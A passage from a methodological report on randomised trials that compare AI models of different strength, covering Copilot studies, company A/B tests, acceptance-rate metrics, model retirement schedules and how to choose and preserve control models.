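### More contributions after a Copilot upgrade

An earlier natural experiment seems to show the opposite. GitHub's Copilot assistant launched in October 2021 with support for the programming language Python but not R, although the underlying model could write both. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) uses this business decision to compare 1,187 Python packages (free add-ons that volunteers maintain) with as many similar R packages. It counts commits, the individual changes that contributors save to a project.

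After the launch, Python packages gained about 6.8 commits per quarter relative to R packages, a 40% increase over their earlier average. This is the total effect of having an assistant, because the R programmers had no comparable one. The researchers then split the period at June 2022, when, they say, GitHub upgraded the model.

| Extra commits per package per quarter | From launch | Added after June 2022 |
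|---|---|---|
| Commits that add a new function | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Other commits | 5.0 | 1.8 |

The combined gain rose from about 5.6 commits to 7.7. If the model had been the only thing to change in June 2022, the difference of 2.1 commits would be the incremental effect of the better model. The researchers conclude that better models mainly increase routine maintenance. They found the same pattern when they compared Rust, which Copilot supported, with Haskell, which it didn't.

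However, Copilot also became more widely available that month. SiliconANGLE's *GitHub’s AI-powered developer assistant Copilot is now available to all programmers* (2022) reports that on 21 June 2022 GitHub ended a year of limited testing and put Copilot on sale to every individual developer. More people using the same model would also have produced more commits. The Rust and Haskell comparison can't separate the two effects, because the wider release reached Rust programmers at the same time.

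It isn't clear that the model changed in June 2022. The announcement the researchers cite for the upgrade dates from February 2023. In it, GitHub (2023) describes a new model without saying when it was introduced, and mentions June 2022 only as the month Copilot for individuals launched.

Yeverechyahu and colleagues could see how much work each package received but not who used Copilot, so they can't separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more users. Their checks suggest that the number of users mattered. When they dropped the first three quarters after the launch, the overall effect grew, which they attribute to wider adoption. A steady rise in users would make contributions higher after any later date, even if the model hadn't improved. The study is good evidence that having Copilot increased contributions, but weak evidence about what a better model added, so it does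 little to contradict Hua.

### Companies that keep some users on the old model

A company that runs an AI product can give a new model to a random share of its users, leave the rest on the old one and compare the two groups. Software companies call this an A/B test. It is a randomised trial with a weaker-model control, usually far larger than any academic one, and the control group uses the model that customers already have.

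*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by teams at Microsoft, explains how this works for a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Microsoft picks a small random fraction of eligible users and divides them equally between the current model and a candidate, usually for at least a week so that the test covers every day of the week. It checks that each group received its intended share of users, since a shortfall would suggest a fault in the assignment. In one test, a single model replaced two of the three that Copilot had been using. Suggestions appeared 6.8% sooner, and the model's responses were 59% shorter.

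That candidate only had to match the old system on quality, and none of the quality measures got significantly worse. The Microsoft teams recognise that this doesn't prove the two are equal, so they also look at how wide the intervals are and delay a release if the results are too uncertain to rule out harm. When they tested another model against that candidate, they didn't multiply the two results to get a total improvement, because the tests had different users, dates and control groups.

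A test published by Google comes closer to measuring finished work. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Gemini with a version that Google had trained on its own code and documents. The test covered 29,000 Google developers over seven working days in September 2025, and nearly all of the use involved Gemini 2.5 Pro or its customised equivalent. Developers were randomly assigned to one of the two versions, and nobody was told who had which.

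| Outcome | Customised model compared with ordinary Gemini |
|---|---|
| Exchanges needed per request | −23.1% |
| Time per request | −8.9% |
| Blocks of code accepted | +4.5% |
| Accepted code surviving into the final submission | +16.8% |
| Submitted changes that used the agent | +11% to +14% |

The blinding failed for at least some developers. Some in the control group complained that the model had become worse, and some tried to get around the experiment to regain the customised version. Because the trial took a good model away from them, some of the difference between the groups may reflect their annoyance. Anyone who managed to switch back would have made the groups look more alike. Google's experience suggests that giving developers a weaker model can provoke a milder form of the resistance METR met when it asked developers to work without AI.

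The rise of 11% to 14% also covers only the changes in which developers used the agent. A developer who found ordinary Gemini frustrating may have written the code by hand and submitted that, so total output could have been the same in both groups. Even so, the test shows that the choice of model can affect real work when only one model is adapted to a company's private software.

Some companies don't keep a control group during a rollout. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes how Meta gave all its engineers each new model for fixing problems raised by code reviewers, because it wanted everyone to have the best one available. The share of fixable comments that ended in an applied fix was 5.6 percentage points higher with one new model than with GPT-4o, and 9.2 points higher with a larger model. Because everyone switched, those gains could partly come from changes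 in the engineers, the comments or the software around the model.

### Why acceptance rates are a weak outcome

Companies often judge a coding model by its acceptance rate, the share of its suggestions that people accept. But a model can raise this rate by making fewer suggestions. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, of which 40 each have a 60% chance of acceptance and 60 each have a 10% chance. People accept 30. If the assistant stops showing the 60 less likely to be accepted, its acceptance rate doubles from 30% to 60%, but people accept only 24 suggestions.

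Developers of these tools set that trade-off deliberately. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of how the company Cursor trains the model behind its code editor's suggestions. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

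0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to speak only when p is above 25%. Raising the penalty would raise the acceptance rate without making the model any better at predicting code.

Tests of real upgrades show the effect. GitHub has published results for three new versions of its next-edit model, each compared with the version then in use, and Cursor has published similar figures for a new version of its own model. If both groups had the same opportunities, the change in the number of suggestions accepted is the change in the number shown multiplied by the change in the acceptance rate.

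| New model | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor | −21% | +28% | +1% |

Of GitHub's three models, the November model had the largest rise in acceptance rate, but people probably accepted slightly fewer of its suggestions than before. It may still have been the better model, since it interrupted people much less often. The April model had the smallest rise in acceptance rate and by far the largest rise in accepted suggestions.

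Changes to the surrounding software can have the same effect. In Microsoft's tests, users dismissed 22% fewer suggestions when the software stopped repeating ones they had ignored, with no change to the model. In a separate test, replacing the model and adjusting the software together cut dismissals by only 10%.

Acceptance rate also counts a completed bracket the same as a completed function. GitHub's *The road to better completions* acknowledges that the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters people keep. A later model improved by 20% on that measure and by 12% on acceptance rate. At Google, the survival of accepted code rose almost four times as much as acceptance did. RealHumanEval found that kept code was a better guide than either acceptance or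 programmers' preferences.

Code that survives may have taken a long time to write, and a long function that survives may be worse than a short one. A company that already assigns models at random could count all the work each developer finishes, with or without AI, and have other people judge a sample of it without knowing which model was used. That would avoid most of the problems in Hua's study, because the stronger model would be assigned at random and the people who wrote the code would no longer be its only judges.

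## How quickly the comparison model goes out of date

A company that tests its own models can keep the old one running until the test ends. Most other researchers use models that run on a provider's computers, and the provider can withdraw or alter them. Even a model that stays available and unchanged can stop being typical of what people use. By the time a trial's results come out, both the older and the newer model may be out of date.

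### When the provider withdraws the model

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations* list the dates when the two companies cut off access to older models. The table shows those dates alongside four published trials.

| Trial | Models withdrawn | Data collected | Date of withdrawal | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting (Schoenegger and colleagues) | DaVinci-003 | November 2023 | 4 January 2024 | About 2 months |
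| Coding with an agent (Chen and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | April–May 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 9 months |
| Planning a biological attack (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | By May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Copying pictures (Jahani and colleagues) | DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 | December 2023 | 12 May 2026 | 29 months |

In July 2023, four months before the forecasting trial used DaVinci-003 as the control, OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down. The same shutdown removed the base GPT-3 and InstructGPT models used in the early writing experiments. Since May 2026, nobody outside OpenAI has been able to rerun the saved prompts from the picture-copying experiment on either of the original models.

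The control is more likely than the stronger model to be withdrawn during a trial, because it is usually older. Anthropic sets the earliest retirement date for each current model at one year after release and promises at least 60 days' notice. A trial of a brand-new model can therefore count on about a year, but a trial that uses last year's model as its control may be able to count on only the notice period. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date on 15 October 2026 and is still available, but Anthropic could give notice at any time. The laboratory trial of novices lasted eight weeks, so a 60-day notice period would leave a trial of that length only four days for recruitment and a pilot.

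The 2025 Claude models that Anthropic has already retired lasted 12 to 14 months, counting from the date in each model's name. Opus 3 and Haiku 3, from early 2024, lasted 22 and 25 months.

In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it was retiring its Codex models. It now promises at least six months' notice for models in general release, unless safety or compliance requires it to act sooner. In October 2026, OpenAI gave only three months' notice for the last GPT-4o snapshots, with no explanation in its list of model retirements.

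Different services also drop the same model at different times. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT for 13 February 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* (2026). Microsoft Learn lists 31 March as the retirement date for two GPT-4o snapshots on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI kept the first of those snapshots in its programming interface (API) until 23 October and will keep the second until 14 January 2027.

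Even published shutdown dates can be unreliable. OpenAI's list gave both 26 March and 23 October 2026 for the November 2023 preview of GPT-4-Turbo, which is probably the version used in the forecasting trial. A user reported in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the model was already gone in March. A team that had planned around the later date would have lost almost seven months of access.

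### When the provider changes the model

Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists in July and August 2025. One specialist had begun designing a cybersecurity study when publicly available models could run code and install software. One of those models then began refusing many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. In a three-month trial, early and late participants would have used different tools without anyone knowing.

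Paskov and colleagues consider this the only one of the nine difficulties in their analysis that arises from properties specific to language models. The interviews show that it happens but cannot show how often. Ten of the 16 specialists interviewed had worked on only one uplift study, and just one came from an AI company.

If researchers leave the date off a model's name, the model they are using can change without their knowledge. OpenAI released four dated snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo between March 2023 and January 2024, and the undated name "gpt-3.5-turbo" eventually pointed to the last of them. A team that used the undated name in early 2023 and again in late 2024 would have switched models without changing its software.

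Suppose that halfway through the insurer's trial, last year's model starts refusing more requests, so batches take 7.5 hours instead of 7. The control group's average over the whole trial rises to 7.25 hours, and the new model's apparent saving rises from 1 hour to 1.25, although the new model hasn't changed. If a new safety filter had instead slowed both groups by half an hour, the difference would still be 1 hour. Paskov and colleagues draw the same distinction. A change that affects both groups equally can leave the comparison fair, but the result describes a changing system instead of one fixed model.

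Researchers can catch changes to either model during a trial by sending both models the same test questions every day. If the answers shift, they can separately analyse the people who took part before and after the shift. This works only if the control and treatment groups take part over the same period. If the whole control group goes first, researchers can't tell a change in the model from a difference between the groups.

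### When people move on to better tools

A model can remain available long after most people have stopped using it. GPT-4o was the stronger of the two models in ChatBench (2025). By the time OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, only 0.1% of daily users still chose it, according to the news site Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026). Most people use whichever model a chatbot offers first, so this share may reflect OpenAI's choice of default more than users' preferences. Researchers could still reach GPT-4o through the API for another 11 months, so they could easily have used it as a control when almost nobody was still using it in a chatbot.

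OpenAI's recommended replacements for its models give a rough idea of how quickly a leading model's abilities reach cheaper ones. In November 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both GPT-4o, the flagship of May 2024, and GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. This suggests that by late 2026 a small model could do the work of a flagship from two and a half years earlier. The lag may be much shorter, since Luna could be far better than GPT-4o. However, a small model isn't necessarily free.

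The further free tools lag behind a new paid model, the larger the difference a trial is likely to find between them. Suppose each year of progress cuts task time by 8%. A new model then saves about 4% over a free one that is six months behind, 8% over one that is a year behind, and 15% over one that is two years behind. If people's times vary as much as in the earlier sample-size examples, a trial would need about 3,250 people per group to detect the 4% saving. When free tools are close behind the best models, a trial against them may be too expensive to run.

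### When the results come out too late

The delay between collecting data and publishing them varies widely.

| Trial | Data collected | Published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding with an agent (Chen and colleagues) | April–May 2025 | July 2025 | About 2 months |
| Consultants, analysts and managers (Merali) | Until some time after 7 August 2025 | 25 December 2025 | Under 5 months |
| Novices in a laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | Summer 2025 | 2026 | At least 4 months |
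| Customer-service staff (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond) | From 2020–2021 | Working paper 2023, journal 2025 | 2 to 5 years |

The August date in Merali's row is for the GPT-5 snapshot, the newest model in the trial. The last row is *Generative AI at Work*, an influential study of a company that gave its support agents an AI assistant. Its data begin when the company introduced the model, which Merali puts in 2020–2021, so the delay after data collection ended was shorter than the table suggests. The table also shows that much of the wait comes from journals, since researchers who post a paper themselves can do so within months.

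Models can still go out of date within months. By the time Merali's paper came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5.1. METR published its comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 in November 2026, five months after Fable 5's release. By then, judging by Anthropic's list, Fable 5.1 and four Opus models newer than Opus 4.6 had come out. Research on these problems is no faster. RAND published Paskov, Wei and colleagues' *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026) on 19 March, more than six months after the last interview.

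Researchers also can't easily repeat a trial with newer models. One of the specialists described reviewers who ask why a study didn't try some other model. A researcher could answer by rerunning a benchmark, but a trial needs a new group of participants. By the time they finish, reviewers could ask the same question about an even newer model.

### Which part of a result goes out of date

An old result, such as METR's 1.8-fold speed-up, remains true of the models and people in its trial, but the technology that readers compare it with changes.

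Paskov and colleagues therefore distinguish a study's control group from its baseline, or reference point. The baseline is the state of technology against which people judge the size of the result, often across several studies. An employer whose staff already use Opus 5.5 has a different reference point from METR's control group, so it can't use the 1.8 figure to estimate the benefit of buying a newer model.

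The specialists suggested that researchers state which earlier tool or way of working the AI replaces, and that each field agree on standard sets of tools for control groups. Standard sets would make studies easier to compare, but someone would have to decide when to update them.

One of the specialists also raised the "boiling frog" problem from the debate about marginal risk, in which each step looks small because the reference point moves up with every new model. How much of the total increase a series of trials will miss depends on how the researchers choose each control.

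### Three rules for choosing the model

Researchers who run a trial every year could give the control group one fixed old snapshot every time, the release before the newest one, or whatever participants use at the time. Suppose a job takes ten hours with the year 0 model, and each yearly release cuts the time by 8%. The 8% is Merali's headline figure, which is open to doubt, but any steady rate would work in this example.

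| Year | Time with the newest model | Saving over the previous release | Saving over the year-0 snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 hours | | |
| 1 | 9.20 hours | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 8.46 hours | 8% | 15% |
| 3 | 7.79 hours | 8% | 22% |

If each yearly release cuts task time by 8% relative to the one before, a rolling comparison against the previous release shows an 8% reduction every year. A fixed comparison against the original model shows a reduction of 1 − 0.92³, or about 22%, in year 3. After nine years the newest model would have cut the original time by more than half, but the rolling comparison would still show 8%.

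Suppose a regulator investigates any model that saves an attacker more than 10% of the time needed with the previous release. None of these models would trigger an investigation. If the regulator instead investigated any model that saved more than 20% of the time needed with the year-0 snapshot, it would open an investigation in year 3.

A fixed snapshot suits anyone who needs to know the total change, such as a government preparing for misuse or an economist measuring the effect of several years of progress. It also allows smaller trials, because the difference between it and newer models grows over time. Detecting the 22% difference would take about 90 people per group, compared with about 810 for the 8% difference.

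But people change even if the model they use stays fixed. One specialist pointed out that studying the same people again six months later would give different results, because they would be more familiar with language models. By year 3, some of the control group will have habits that suit newer models, and some may resent being given a three-year-old model, as developers resented working without one. If people have become worse at using the old model, a fixed comparison can make progress look faster than it is.

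Comparing each model with the previous release suits a buyer who upgrades every time, or a developer deciding whether to replace the model in a product. A company that skips two releases needs the 22% figure, because that is the difference its staff will experience. The company could also calculate it by combining the three rolling results, if the trials were similar enough.

The remaining rule is to give the control group whatever participants now use. This suits an employer deciding whether to buy the newest model for its staff, or a company that wants to know what its release adds to the help attackers can already get. The result depends on people's habits as well as on the models. Suppose that in year 3 half the staff use the year-2 model and half still use the year-1 model. Their average time is 8.83 hours, so the new model saves about 12%. If they had all been using the year-2 model,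 it would save 8%. Two trials under this rule can therefore give different results even when the models improve at a steady rate, so researchers need to record what each person in the control group used.

None of the three rules shows how well people will use a model once they have had years to learn how. One of the specialists thought that researchers often confuse this with how well people use the model now. Later performance may matter more for safety decisions, because a released model stays in use while its users improve.

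### Keeping an old model available

A fixed comparison needs a model that stays available, so open-weight models are the obvious candidates. Other researchers can still run the Llama half of ChatBench, but they will lose the ability to run the GPT-4o half in January 2027 at the latest.

Even when a model's weights are available, an outside service may run a compressed version of the model or drop it altogether, as happened with the CodeLlama models in the coding trial. Researchers therefore need to keep the weights, the software that runs them, the settings and the hidden instructions. Few people may use the chosen model, so it serves better as a fixed baseline than as an example of the AI tools people have.

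For closed models, the specialists proposed that providers guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, if necessary through secure access for approved researchers. Anthropic offered something close to this in 2024, when its *Model Deprecations* list gave a "Guaranteed Available Until" month for newer snapshots. All four models with this guarantee stayed available for roughly 4 to 13 months beyond it. The current list gives tentative dates.

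Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for "ongoing and comparative studies" when it retires a model. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models public again at some point. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to programmers on request. Anthropic intends to approve these requests liberally. It does not promise the same access to other retired models, because its costs rise roughly in proportion to the number it keeps running. OpenAI can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a customer after a model's shutdown date.

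A guaranteed snapshot also preserves only the model. Many studies set a model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. Anthropic removed that setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so repeating such a study exactly requires an older version of the API as well as the older model. OpenAI scheduled its tools for storing reusable prompts and running evaluations to close on 30 November 2026. A team that kept its only copy of a trial's prompts there could lose them even if the model remained available.

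### A group shared between trials

Researchers who can't keep one model forever can connect their trials by including in each new trial a group that uses a model from the previous trial. Because the model is the same in both trials, any change in that group's results shows that the people or the conditions have changed.

Suppose the insurer runs one trial in 2025 and another in 2026, with the same kind of claims. Model B is the newer model in the first trial and the control in the second.

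| Trial | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10.0 hours | 9.2 hours | |
| 2026 | | 8.8 hours | 8.1 hours |

Setting model C's 8.1 hours against model A's 10 suggests a saving of 19%. But staff also became faster with model B, from 9.2 hours to 8.8, probably because they had become better at using AI. Multiplying the two fair comparisons removes that gain:

(9.2 ÷ 10) × (8.1 ÷ 8.8) = 0.85

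Model C therefore saves about 15% over model A, and the other four percentage points come from the staff's practice. This assumes that practice would have sped up people using model A by the same proportion as people using model B. It also assumes that the difference between 9.2 and 8.8 isn't due to chance, which a small trial couldn't establish.

In a rolling comparison, the newest model in one trial (model B) becomes the control in the next, so the two trials are linked only if model B stays available until the second one ends. If each trial takes two months and the first begins on the day model B is released, yearly trials need model B for 14 months, which is as long as any of the retired 2025 Claude models lasted. Running trials twice a year, as METR's post on the laboratory trial proposed, would cut this to eight months. Adding a small group that uses the same open-weight model to every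 trial would also link the trials, and no provider could withdraw that model, but the smaller the group, the less precise the link.

### Recording what a trial used

The easiest remedy is to record exactly what participants had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the same model version throughout a trial and reporting the model, its version, its settings and the prompts. It lists changes to the model during a study as a threat to identifying what caused a difference, and later changes as a threat to checking the result. If the system changed midway, the guidelines recommend testing whether the conclusions still hold after accounting for the change.

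They also offer a template sentence for stating a result, with blanks for the people and task, the AI, the size of the effect, the comparison and the study period. These details make the result hard to mistake for the effect of AI in general. METR's result would read roughly like this: "On a task of speeding up a fine-tuning script, assignment to Fable 5 cut working time by 44% compared with assignment to Opus 4.6, over eight-hour sessions in 2026."

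Later readers can use version numbers to identify the models a trial compared, but they can't run a model that its provider has withdrawn. The guidelines distinguish rerunning an analysis on the same data from repeating a study with new participants. Once the control model is withdrawn, researchers can only rerun the analysis, so they should also save the chat logs and finished work when they run the trial. Graders could then assess the old work alongside new work without knowing which is which.

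According to the guidelines, nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. A useful addition for trials with a weaker-model control would be a note of the best free and paid models available on the day the trial began. A reader three years later could then work out how the control compared with them, even if the control model was no longer familiar.

### Bringing early studies up to date

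A calculation may be able to update the result of an old trial that nobody can rerun. In the translation paper, Merali tried this with the two studies behind Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on the economy. *Generative AI at Work* had found a 14% gain for customer-service staff. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) had found a 40% gain on professional writing tasks with an early version of ChatGPT. Both studies compared people who had a model with people who had none.

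Merali estimates that the customer-service model took about 10²³ calculations to train, and the early ChatGPT about ten times as many. The largest models in the translation trial took about 10²⁵. Merali uses the translation results to calculate what share of the largest model's benefit a smaller one would provide, then divides each early result by that share.

| Study | Original gain | Share of the largest model's benefit | Rescaled gain |
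|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 14% | 54.9% | 14 ÷ 0.549 = 25.5% |
| Professional writing | 40% | 72.8% | 40 ÷ 0.728 = 54.9% |

The average rises from 27% to about 40%. Merali then extends the same line to the models expected in 2030, which gives gains of 39.1% and 84.4%.

In this report's terms, Merali adds an incremental effect from one kind of work to an old total effect from another. The calculation requires a better model to increase the benefit by the same proportion in both. If moving from a small model to a large one adds 80% to the benefit for translators, it must also add 80% for customer-service staff, even if they benefit much less overall.

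Merali argues that the assumption probably makes the rescaled figures too low. Translation is among the occupations most exposed to AI, so small models may already provide most of the possible benefit there, leaving less for large models to add than in other jobs. This argument about translation is plausible, but it isn't evidence about customer service. An assistant that suggests replies during a live conversation may add little more once its suggestions are good enough, because the customer still needs time to explain the problem.

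Merali's later trial provides a rough check on the assumption that the proportions are the same for every task. Among translators, a tenfold increase in compute saved about a quarter as much time as having an average model instead of none. Among consultants, analysts and managers, it saved roughly two-thirds as much time as having any model. If the assumption were true, these two fractions should match. The results don't support it, but they are too uncertain to disprove it, since neither of the two savings in the later trial was statistically significant.

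Even if the assumption holds, the rescaled figures are very imprecise. Rebuilding the calculation from Merali's published regressions gives about 29% for customer service, compared with Merali's 25.5%. Across the 95% interval for the effect of compute, that figure ranges from about 18% to 68%. The model in the writing study is closer in scale to the newer models, so the range there is narrower, about 45% to 66%. These ranges leave out the uncertainty in the original studies and in the benefit of having a model at all.

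A call centre could test the assumption directly by giving some staff a 2023 model, some a current model and some no AI. Open-weight models such as Llama 2 make this possible.
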